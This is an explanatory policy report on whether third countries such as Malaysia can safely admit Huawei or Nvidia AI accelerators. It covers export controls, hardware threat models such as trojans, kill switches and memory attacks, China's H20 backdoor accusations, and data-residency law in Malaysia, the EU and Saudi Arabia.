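# Admitting distrusted AI accelerators: data rules, monitoring and export controls in third countries

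## What is being admitted, and whose permission does it need?

Malaysia is spending 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million) on a national AI system meant to give it more control over its own data, and in September 2026 it was leaning towards chips from Huawei, a Chinese company that the United States restricts, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). By December, after American pressure, the plan had become two systems, one with Chinese technology and one with American, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). In both systems, hardware bought for national control would come from a company that a foreign government can give orders to.

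Many governments outside the United States and China face some version of this choice. They want accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. The leading designs come from American and Chinese companies, and the US and Chinese governments distrust each other's products. The usual response is conditional admission, which lets a distrusted vendor's equipment run in the country as long as certain data stays there and somebody inspects and monitors the machines. Whether such conditions can work depends on what the buyer receives, which is much more than a chip, and on which governments have a say over it.

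### What arrives with an accelerator

An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large grids of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same job. In the usual layout, according to the research group Epoch AI, one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data. Both rest on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring connects them. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of memory in a single package.

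Even a single chip package can contain parts from several countries. The Ascend 910C was Huawei's leading chip of 2025 and the one Malaysia was considering. According to Epoch AI, a teardown found that it contained logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. In such a case, "Chinese accelerator" means that a Chinese company designed, sells and supports the chip.

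The package goes onto a circuit board, and several boards go into a server alongside ordinary processors. Most such servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely switch the machine on and off, check its temperature and replace its low-level software, often through its own network port and even when the main system is down. The controller's maker may be neither the chip's designer nor the data centre's operator. A government that has already decided whether to trust Nvidia may still have to assess the company that assembled the server.

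The buyer is also admitting the network that links the chips. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of accelerators (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*), and the chips lose time whenever they wait for each other's results. Nvidia links 72 GPUs closely in one rack. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, and the company plans systems of 8,192. This makes the problem bigger for a buyer with doubts about Huawei, because the Ascend's main selling point as a system is the links between the chips, and Huawei supplies those too.

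The software comes in layers. Firmware starts the device and controls its basic functions. The vendor usually writes it and signs it cryptographically so that the device won't run any other firmware. Drivers let the server's operating system send work to the accelerator. Developers write and tune their models in programming software that runs on top of the drivers, called CUDA at Nvidia and CANN at Huawei. All of these layers need updates for as long as the machines run, to fix faults and support new models. When something breaks that the operator can't fix, the vendor's engineers work on it on site or over a remote connection. An inspection at delivery therefore covers only the first version of the software the buyer will run.

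### Who makes them, and how far apart they are

Nvidia leads the market. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) lists Nvidia's competitors in running trained models as Huawei, Google, AMD, Amazon's cloud division AWS and OpenAI. Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer, and Epoch AI has made the most detailed public comparison of the two companies. In the table, the Huawei price is an assumption, and the last two rows cover all the AI chips each company makes in the year. A petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second, and an H100 is the Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

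| Epoch AI's figures for 2026 | Nvidia (B300) | Huawei (Ascend 950DT) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers | 13.5 petaflops | 2 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 terabytes per second | 4 terabytes per second |
| Price per chip | about $40,000 | about $20,000 |
| Company's output, chips | 5.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Company's output, in H100 equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 |

Per chip, Nvidia leads Huawei by a factor of nearly seven in arithmetic performance and two in memory bandwidth. Per dollar, the arithmetic gap shrinks to a factor of about 3.4 and the bandwidth gap disappears. Huawei's output for the year has less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

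These are figures on paper, and sources disagree about what they mean in use. Epoch AI thinks the real gap is probably wider, since CANN is far less mature than CUDA and leaves more of the chip idle. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed", and cite the Ascend versions of its own programming tools that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in September. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, says that its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens (fragments of words) per second on each Ascend 950DT, which Downing reports as a match for rival models on Nvidia's GB300, a product built around the B300. Because the comparison is between different models, it reflects MiniMax's engineering as well as Huawei's. It also covers only decoding, the stage in which a model writes its answer and must repeatedly reread its parameters.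 Memory bandwidth limits that stage more than arithmetic does, and bandwidth is where the Ascend is least far behind, so MiniMax's result and Epoch AI's table can both be accurate. Ascend chips might serve a ministry well if it wants to run an existing model on its own files, while a country hoping to train a leading model from scratch would face the full gap.

Buyers may find it harder to get the chips than to accept their speed. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei relies on, is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers in China face waits of more than a year for the newest chips, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, so if its sales there stop, domestic customers will want many more Ascends. Huawei is nonetheless exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets and will start selling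 its next generation, the Ascend 960, in 2027, as The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). It has also brought its schedule forward by several quarters, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026). Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail by three to four years until at least 2030.

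Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make about 430,000 more of the older 910C in 2026, and that their memory comes from a stockpile of Samsung parts and from HBM smuggled into China in 2025. A foreign government buying 910Cs would have good reason to ask which source the memory in its chips came from.

### Three governments with a say

A buyer first needs permission from the host country, where the accelerators will run. That country decides what may enter and on what terms. The vendor's home state can forbid the sale, and after a sale its law still binds the company that signs the firmware and employs the engineers. Another state may also claim jurisdiction over the technology inside the chip, even if neither buyer nor seller is in its territory.

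An Nvidia chip in Malaysia needs the agreement of two governments, Malaysia and the United States, because the United States is both the vendor's home state and the state with a claim on the technology. A Huawei chip also needs China's agreement, because China is the vendor's home state and the United States still has a claim on the technology. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) describes the American position as regulation of "a transaction between two other countries". In 2025 Washington warned that using Huawei's 910C anywhere might break US export rules, including General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item known to be involved in an export violation.

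None of these governments can consent on another's behalf. Nvidia obtained some US licences to sell its H200 chip to China, but Beijing then withheld approval for about 600,000 of the chips to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite.

### Four terms

**Export control** is a state's power to require permission before certain goods, software or know-how go to certain places or people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) sets out its legal basis, which covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single foreign country. A controlled chip therefore stays controlled after delivery, and reselling it within Kuala Lumpur can require an American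 licence. Whether a licence is needed also depends on who the buyer is, not only where it is located. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), advanced chips need a licence when they are going to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in one of a group of countries that includes China.

The **foreign direct product rule** extends these controls to goods made outside the United States. It has several versions, and BIS added more in December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. Generally, an item falls under US rules if it meets two tests, even if it has never been in the United States. First, it must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, the rule must cover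 its destination or someone involved in the deal. Many chips meet the first test because much of the world's chipmaking uses American design software or machinery. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that when BIS placed two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries on its list of restricted companies, it declared that any foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) would need a BIS licence before sending them their own chips.

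**Total processing performance**, or TPP, is the measure by which US rules sort chips by power. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the input numbers. If a chip handles several sizes, the highest result counts. The Ascend 950DT performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is 500 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so its TPP is 2 × 500 × 8 = 8,000. It runs twice as fast on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is again 8,000. Any chip at 4,800 or above belongs to the most tightly controlled class.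 The B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second and has a TPP of 54,000, far above the 21,000 ceiling below which BIS has been willing since January 2026 to consider sales to China case by case. TPP measures only a chip's computing power. The foreign direct product rule determines whether American law applies to a Huawei chip at all. High-bandwidth memory has a separate threshold, based on its bandwidth per square millimetre, and needs its own licence to go to China, which is why it matters where the 910C's memory came from.

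**Data residency** is a requirement to store or process specified data inside a country. Malaysia's project illustrates the aim, though not a legal rule. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project, which is intended to keep sensitive government information within the country. A residency requirement concerns where data is located, so it can be met on any vendor's hardware.

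### Safe, lawful at home, lawful abroad

Proposals for conditional admission often treat three separate questions as one: whether the equipment is safe to use, whether the data is handled lawfully, and whether the transaction is lawful under foreign export rules. Engineers and security agencies judge safety by examining chips, firmware and network traffic. The host country's regulators judge data handling under its privacy and secrecy laws. Foreign officials judge the transaction under their export rules by considering how powerful the chip is, how it was made and who will use it.

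If Malaysian inspectors took an Ascend system apart and found nothing wrong, they would have learned something valuable about its safety, but the American warning would still stand because it was never based on a claim that the chip was unsafe to its user. Keeping the system in a Malaysian government building and never deliberately sending files abroad might fully satisfy a residency rule, but if someone abroad controlled the system through its management controller, they could still gain access.

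American hardware can also meet one requirement without meeting another. BIS's January 2026 rule for sales to China requires an independent laboratory to test samples of every shipment. The laboratory confirms the chip's speed, memory and connections to prevent the sale of chips that are too powerful. A pass does not show whether the chip has hidden functions. A data centre whose equipment is trusted and whose host country has no objection to it can still be restricted by export law. Kok and colleagues report that bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site meant to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The pause followed new US rules in November 2026 that barred data centres abroad from supplying Chinese clients with significant computing power without a licence.

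Export-law requirements can also change after the machines are running. BIS has told genuine data centre operators that its recent guidance doesn't require them to stop using or servicing the advanced chips they already have, but only "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. A host government can also demand that operators follow the foreign rule, as Malaysia did in November when it told its data centres to comply with the American restrictions, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

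Choosing one or two vendors also doesn't settle what happens to the data. Malaysia had designed its project as a single platform for government data, including classified material. It now plans two systems, and officials are still working out how to run them side by side and which data each should hold, according to 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's December report.

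## What harm could a distrusted accelerator do?

Malaysian officials need to know what could go wrong on each of their two systems before they can decide which data belongs on which. A distrusted accelerator could leak the data or the model it works on, or give wrong answers. Somebody abroad could switch it off. Outsiders could break in through an accidental defect. The supply of spare parts, updates and support could also stop. These harms have different causes, from a hidden circuit to a refusal to ship, so a condition that blocks one may not prevent another.

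### A citizen's record inside the server

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office asks a language model to summarise a citizen's file. The request travels to a government data centre, passes through a server to an accelerator, and comes back as a summary. In a typical installation the record passes through or ends up in these places:

| Where the record is | Is it readable there? | Ways out of the building |
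|---|---|---|
| Network card | Usually not, because the request is still in encrypted form | Direct: sending data is the card's job |
| Host processor and main memory | Yes, because the server decrypts the request here | Through the network card, for any program with permission |
| Accelerator memory | Yes, as numbered word fragments that the model's vocabulary turns back into text | Normally through the host or a network card |
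| Logs | Yes, if the operator records requests and answers | To a log server, sometimes to an outside monitoring service |
| Crash reports | Sometimes, as scraps of memory from the moment of failure | To the vendor, if the operator sends them for diagnosis |

The accelerator has to process the record in readable form because computing on encrypted data is still far too slow for large models. Some accelerators can encrypt data as it travels between the host and their own memory. That protects the record from the data centre operator, but not from the chip's designer, because the chip decrypts the data. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are stored in the same memory.

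An Nvidia GPU passes data to the host or to a network card beside it because it has no ordinary network port of its own. Huawei builds a network interface into its Ascend 910 series so that chips in different servers can exchange data directly, which gives an inspector one more connection to trace. The management controller has a separate connection and is not involved in answering the clerk, but in some designs it can read the server's main memory.

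To leak the record, a vendor needs code in a place where the record is readable, and a way to get it out. The vendor's driver may already provide the code, since it runs on the host with wide permissions and could copy the record without any hidden circuit in the chip. The way out could be an internet connection, a remote support session, a crash report or an engineer with a storage device. Stealing a model's weights would involve hiding much more traffic, because a record takes up a few kilobytes, while a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte.

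Some outside connections have innocent purposes. The *Security Statement* for one component of Huawei's Ascend software lists two public internet addresses in the component's code. One supplies a tool for building the software, and the other supplies Python packages needed both to build the component and to run it. Leaving the connection open also leaves a path for other traffic, so an operator who wants a sealed system has to close it and keep local copies of those packages.

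An accelerator is easier to seal off than a telecom switch or base station. A base station has to connect to subscribers' phones and a switch has to forward other people's traffic, so neither can work in isolation, and stolen data could hide in the huge legitimate flow. An accelerator can do useful work in a room with a single gateway that lets questions in and answers out. That should make leaks easier to prevent than in telecoms, at least for a ministry's internal system. A commercial cloud that rents out accelerators over the internet is much closer to the telecom case. Accelerators are riskier in one respect, because they have to work on the content itself, whereas much of the traffic through a switch is encrypted end to end, leaving only addresses and timings readable.

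### Wrong answers and dead machines

Sealing the room gives less protection against corrupted results, because the damage happens inside. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) proposed hiding circuitry in AI hardware that would either expose the trained model or change its predictions. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues built such a hardware trojan (a deliberate hidden alteration to a chip's circuits) into a commercial Xilinx accelerator design.

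In this attack, someone with access to the chip's design adds a hardware trojan, dormant circuitry that can replace a few of a model's parameters as they stream through. Once the chip is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of the model, works out the smallest set of parameter changes that will produce a chosen error, and loads them into the trojan through an update or by hand. The chip then produces that error for any input that contains a particular visual pattern and handles all other inputs correctly. In the demonstration, a stop sign with the pattern on it was classified as a right-of-way sign. The trojan changed 30 parameters and made the circuit 0.24% larger, with no loss of speed. Checking the model file would not reveal the attack, because the file never changes.

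A vendor is well placed to do this, since it controls the design and usually the updates. The second stage could also be easy. If a ministry runs a freely downloadable model and hasn't retrained it on its own data, the attacker can download the same model. The experiment proves that the mechanism works in a real accelerator design, but not how well it would steer a large language model towards a particular false answer. The traffic-sign model was tiny. The paper reports that 30 parameters were 0.069% of the total, which implies a model of about 43,000 parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions.

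Switching off a device remotely requires a connection to it and, on well-designed equipment, a command or firmware update cryptographically signed by the vendor. The vendor's home state could get both by ordering the vendor to provide them. A shutdown set before delivery to trigger on a timer or at a temperature threshold would need no connection, so isolating the device wouldn't stop it.

Researchers have found something close to a remote switch in another kind of chip. SecurityWeek reported that they extracted a secret key from an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure. With the key they could disable or reprogram the chip even after its owner had locked it. Responding to headlines that blamed China, Robert Graham of Errata Security agreed that the researchers had found a backdoor, but said there was no evidence that anyone in China had put it there or that it was malicious.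 A capability that could do great harm may have been added for the convenience of the manufacturer's own engineers, and people examining the chip can't always tell whether it was meant to do harm.

If a kill switch were used, people would notice, and the vendor would lose customers worldwide. The vendor's home state would therefore have most reason to use one in a serious crisis, when the host country would most need the machines.

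### Defects and refusals

An accelerator can do harm through an ordinary defect, without any ill will from its vendor. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) attacked the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU also available in the cloud. Their method, Rowhammer, reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from the next row and a stored 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse. They produced eight such flips. A single well-placed flip cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

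The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and the owner had to have turned off error correction, which repairs flipped bits. The A6000 also uses a different type of memory from the high-bandwidth memory in most data centre accelerators. This attack poses little risk to a ministry that has its own machines and keeps error correction on, but more to a cloud provider that divides GPUs among customers.

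*PAGE404* (2026) is directly relevant to the cloud provider's case. Nvidia lets operators split one GPU into partitions and promises that customers in different partitions can't observe each other. *PAGE404* shows that the partitions still share the system that moves data from the host's memory into the GPU's. By timing that system, a spy in one partition could tell with 94% accuracy which of ten programs another customer was running. Two cooperating programs could also pass data between partitions at 8,500 bits per second, which would move a ten-kilobyte record in about ten seconds and a terabyte of model weights in about 30 years.

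Software defects are more routine. Huawei Cloud's *Notice of NVIDIA GPU Driver Vulnerability (CVE-2021-1056)* warns Huawei's customers about a flaw in Nvidia's driver that let a program confined to one compartment reach every GPU in the server. A Huawei notice (2026) describes a publicly known flaw that let attackers take full control of a machine or break out of such a compartment, and refers customers to the company's advisory for fixes. In both cases the operator depends on the vendor for the fix, so a vendor that stops supplying updates also leaves known flaws unfixed.

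The vendor can refuse to provide parts, updates or support, its home state can forbid it to help, or a third government can cut off its suppliers. None of them needs access to the machines or the building to do this. This harm has the best public evidence, because governments do it openly. After Washington's November 2026 rule restricted Chinese firms' use of Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, the Chinese developer Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Another developer, Moonshot AI, warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. These firms lost rented computing power rather than spare parts, but they lost it because of a government rule, while the machines still worked.

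A buyer of Huawei equipment indirectly faces a similar risk, because the research firm TechInsights found foreign parts in the Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Even if Huawei wanted to honour a ten-year support contract, it might be unable to get the parts. Industry insiders say in Yicai's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* that the November rule could also disrupt China's supply of AI chips in the short term, depending on how strictly Washington enforces it and how much Chinese factories can make.

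### China's questions about the H20

The best-known official accusation against an accelerator concerns the H20, a chip Nvidia made to sell in China within American export limits. The US government banned its sale there in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip and hand over supporting documents.

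The CAC gave two reasons, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The CAC cited no test, faulty component or incident. It inferred the risk from real American policy debates. A bill in Congress would have required location verification, and the White House's AI Action Plan proposed exploring it.

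Nvidia denied the charge the same evening, and at greater length a few days later in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues there that any secret way in would help hackers, and cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Nvidia distinguishes a hardwired kill switch from diagnostics, bug reporting and patches, which it says run with the user's knowledge and consent. The denial is categorical about what the chips contain but less reassuring about the future, since a customer who agrees to install a patch rarely knows everything in it, and a government could order a company to change the next one.

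Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, wrote on 9 August that the H20 could contain shutdown thresholds tied to physical conditions, or an altered bootloader (the firmware that starts the chip), and that updates to Nvidia's CUDA software could carry hidden vulnerabilities, according to Schneider and Zhang's *H20 Hate From Official China*. The article was describing possible designs for a backdoor. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, as The Standard reported in *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology, was sceptical of the claims because the announcement had so little detail, according to a remark quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

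On 13 August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of high-end chips to catch smuggling to China. Schneider and Zhang took this as a sign that China's security services had been "onto something". If the anonymous sources were right, the services were partly correct, because the vendor's home state had tampered with chips on their way to buyers. But the officials did it by physically intercepting shipments, which requires no backdoor in the silicon and no help from Nvidia. The report supports careful checks on delivery far more than it supports the claim about the H20.

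China's motives were also mixed. Schneider and Zhang point out that industrial policy ministries gained from anything that pushed customers towards Huawei, and that diplomats in trade talks had reason to play down the value of being allowed to buy the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging the chip's use, with the strongest warnings about government and national security work.

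The restrictions then widened from one chip to all foreign AI chips. In November 2025, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025), a Reuters story, reported new guidance that required new data centre projects with any state funding to use Chinese AI chips. Regulators told state-funded data centres less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Reuters' sources didn't know whether the guidance applied nationwide. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that Beijing would let companies buy Nvidia's more powerful H200 for commercial use but bar the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises from using it. A week later, *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (MLex, 2026) reported a customs notice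 halting H200 imports, while *China drafts rules to restrict Nvidia H200 AI chip acquisitions* (Çelebi, 2026) reported draft rules that would cap purchases rather than ban them.

Some Chinese public bodies have sought the chips despite official suspicion of them. A Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents found over $3 billion in Chinese projects tied to restricted Nvidia processors, including ventures backed by local governments, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026). Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, bought two H200s in October 2026, and its cybersecurity school had rented servers containing H200s in January, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). These buyers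 may have judged the risk small, or they may have needed the computing power.

### The thinner record on Ascend

No comparable inquiry into Huawei's accelerators has produced a public finding. There appears to be no published evidence that Ascend chips contain a backdoor, kill switch or hidden transmitter, or that they have been used to steal a customer's data. The American warning against the 910C was based on export law.

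Outsiders have had little chance to examine Huawei's Ascend chips. The only public information about them came from third-party teardowns, according to *Trump's new chip policy puts spotlight on Huawei's secretive Ascend AI chips* (Chen, 2025). Those teardowns identified who had made the parts, which does not require searching billions of transistors for a hidden function. *What did TechInsights find in Huawei's chips to get banned by China?* (Gülen, 2025) reports that after TechInsights published its findings, China's commerce ministry named the firm an "unreliable entity" and barred Chinese organisations from sharing information with it. The ban is not evidence of what is in the chips, but it is unlikely to encourage other laboratories to examine them.

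No publicly documented case shows a vendor or its home state using an AI accelerator to steal data, falsify results or shut a customer down. Researchers have demonstrated trojans in accelerator designs and exploitable defects in Nvidia products, and officials in Beijing have voiced suspicions about Nvidia. Backdoors do appear in other products. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that security researchers found an apparent one in robot dogs from the Chinese company Unitree, through which anyone could have spied on the owners. It adds that such clear evidence is rare in widely sold consumer technology.

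### What the absence of a backdoor is worth

It is tempting to conclude that the risk is low because nobody has found a backdoor. How far that follows depends on how good the search was. Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a probability *p* that a chip contains a backdoor, and that a search would catch an existing one with probability *d*. If the search finds nothing, and never raises false alarms, the probability falls to

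*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

With *p* at 10%, a search that catches nine backdoors in ten lowers the risk to about 1%, while one that catches one in ten lowers it only to about 9%. These numbers are illustrative, but what the public knows about the Ascend looks much more like the weak search. Independent researchers have studied Nvidia's chips more, but even so, Lin and colleagues had to work out for themselves how the A6000 arranges its memory, because Nvidia keeps that secret. Even a perfect search for backdoors would not rule out undiscovered defects, a later malicious update or a refusal to send spare parts.

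The opposite argument, that a country must refuse a chip because it could contain a backdoor, applies to every accelerator the country hasn't designed and made itself. The argument rightly allows for the weakness of the search for backdoors, but a third country that followed it consistently would have to refuse Nvidia's chips as well as Huawei's. It would probably end up with very little computing power, or with accelerators rented abroad, where it has even less control. A country that refuses only the Chinese chip, or only the American one, needs a further reason to think that one vendor or home state is more likely to do harm. Such reasons may well exist, but the refusal then depends on them, so officials should state and weigh them.

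The argument also doesn't account for what the accelerator is used for. A backdoor can leak only data that the accelerator handles, and only if that data has a route out of the system. If the system helps to choose military targets, the possibility of a hidden function may be reason enough to refuse the accelerator. Even a confirmed backdoor might do little damage in a system that translates tourist leaflets on an isolated network, where a shortage of spare parts would be a greater risk to the country.

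## What do data-residency rules cover, and what do they miss?

When Malaysia announced an earlier AI project with Chinese chips, it argued that Malaysians would store the data in Malaysia, manage it and use it themselves. Zuhair's *Malaysia Becomes the First Nation Outside China to Deploy Huawei's Ascend Chips* quotes the end of the statement: "This is how we can actually safeguard our AI sovereignty." The argument covers the organisation that holds the data, but not the company that made the chips or the government that can give that company orders.

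### Four meanings of data sovereignty

Governments use "data sovereignty" for at least four different requirements: that data is stored in the country, that it is processed there, that only approved people can access it, and that no foreign court or agency can compel anyone to disclose it. Only the first two concern location.

A Malaysian ministry could store its files in Putrajaya, the administrative capital, and send each request to a model running in Singapore. This would comply with a rule that data be stored in Malaysia but break a rule that it be processed there. If the ministry moves the model to Putrajaya too, an administrator in Shenzhen or California might still be able to log in. Even if all the administrators work in Putrajaya, if their employer is an American cloud company, an American court can order it to produce the files.

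Some states deliberately separate where data is stored from whose law governs it. A data embassy is a data centre in one country that remains under the legal control of another, as Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains. Estonia set up the first by agreement with Luxembourg in 2017, so that its government could recover if it lost its systems at home.

The *National Cloud Computing Policy* (2025) from Malaysia's Ministry of Digital also distinguishes data residency, the physical location of data, from data sovereignty, the idea that data is subject to the laws of the nation where it is collected or processed. Under the policy, Malaysia claims jurisdiction over all data generated in the country, wherever it ends up. But another state can claim jurisdiction over the same data on other grounds, such as the nationality of the company holding it, and the company is then subject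 to both countries' laws.

### The law in three host countries

None of the three main data protection laws below requires all personal data to stay in the country, and none puts duties on a company merely because it made the chips.

| Host | Main data protection law | Does it bind the government? | May personal data leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Personal Data Protection Act 2010 (Act 709), amended 2024 | No | Yes, on conditions |
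| European Union | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes, with separate rules for police and an exclusion for national security | Yes, on conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | Personal Data Protection Law of 2021, amended 2023 | Yes | Yes, on conditions |

Malaysia's law is tied unusually directly to hardware. Under Parliament of Malaysia's *Act 709*, a company with no presence in the country must comply if it uses equipment there to process personal data, unless the data is only passing through. The Act exempts the federal and state governments. It also protects only data used in commercial transactions, according to Linklaters' *Data Protected Malaysia*. In 2024 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, confirmed that the Act doesn't bind Padu, a government database of households' social and economic circumstances, but insisted that governments remain responsible for the data they handle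 (Newswav, *Padu unbound by Personal Data Protection Act*). So if the clerk in the benefits office worked in Malaysia, the citizen's file would fall outside the country's main data protection law. In *Malaysia's complex new guidelines on cross-border data transfers*, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf calls the Act "a very limited law" with few means of enforcement.

Malaysian law has become stricter for private companies on data security and simpler on sending data abroad. Malaysia's *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2024* extended the duty to keep data secure to data processors, which handle data on behalf of others. It raised the maximum fine for breaking the Act's principles from 300,000 ringgit to 1 million, with up to three years in prison. It also removed the minister's power to list approved destinations, which took effect in April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's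 *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2024 (Act A1727)*. A company may now send personal data to a country with a substantially similar law or an equivalent level of protection, or rely on an exception such as the person's consent.

Malaysia's actual residency requirement is in its cloud policy, which sorts data into four tiers. Public documents can go in any public cloud. The top tier, which includes classified government documents and data about critical infrastructure, should be stored only in "sovereign cloud zones" inside Malaysia, with encryption keys that Malaysians control. These tiers are recommendations, not law, and for public bodies the classifications in the Official Secrets Act 1972 take precedence.

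The tiers cover where data is stored and who holds the encryption keys, but not whose chips process the data. The policy also calls for encryption of data "in use", but for a large model that still requires trusting the chip's designer.

Two other Malaysian plans would probably leave this gap open. An AI Governance Bill, under consultation in July 2026, would regulate AI systems throughout their life cycle, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026). W.Media's *Malaysia to enact AI law* reports that the law would apply wherever the hardware is located, but not to matters of national security. The second plan is an independent data commission to protect national data sovereignty, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI Governance Bill to be tabled in Parliament this year* (2026).

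The EU is considering a much more ambitious scheme for the cloud services its public bodies buy. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) starts from the view that sovereignty "goes beyond data transfers" and includes being able to keep operating if a foreign government interferes. It was still a proposal in the November update of European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). As Devine (2026), in *Cloud Computing, AI And EU Cloud Control*, summarises it, there would be four levels:

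- Level I requires a provider established in the EU that stores and processes all data there. No foreign law may oblige the provider to report software vulnerabilities to a foreign authority before they are public.
- Level II adds an independent audit, conditions on staff and limits on using the data to train AI.
- Level III excludes any provider or subcontractor under foreign control.
- Level IV requires the provider to control its whole software supply chain, with no possibility of foreign interference.

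Almost every cloud provider serving the public sector would have to meet Level I, and risk assessments would decide which services need more, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Level IV would bar foreign control over the design, development or maintenance of any software component, and the Commission expects about 1% of workloads to need it, according to Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*. If drivers and firmware count as software components, Level IV would exclude Nvidia's accelerators as well as Huawei's. At Level III, a European-owned provider could apparently still run either, if the chip's vendor doesn't count as a subcontractor.

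The levels regulate cloud providers, and the Commission leaves the hardware supply chain to a separate revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The effect may be modest even within the cloud market. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) argues that the scheme is "likely to preserve the status quo" because it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security risk.

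The EU regulates hardware makers through product law. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers of connected hardware and software to build in security and fix vulnerabilities. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting was due to start in September 2026, and most other duties in December 2027. These duties apply to an accelerator wherever its user keeps the data.

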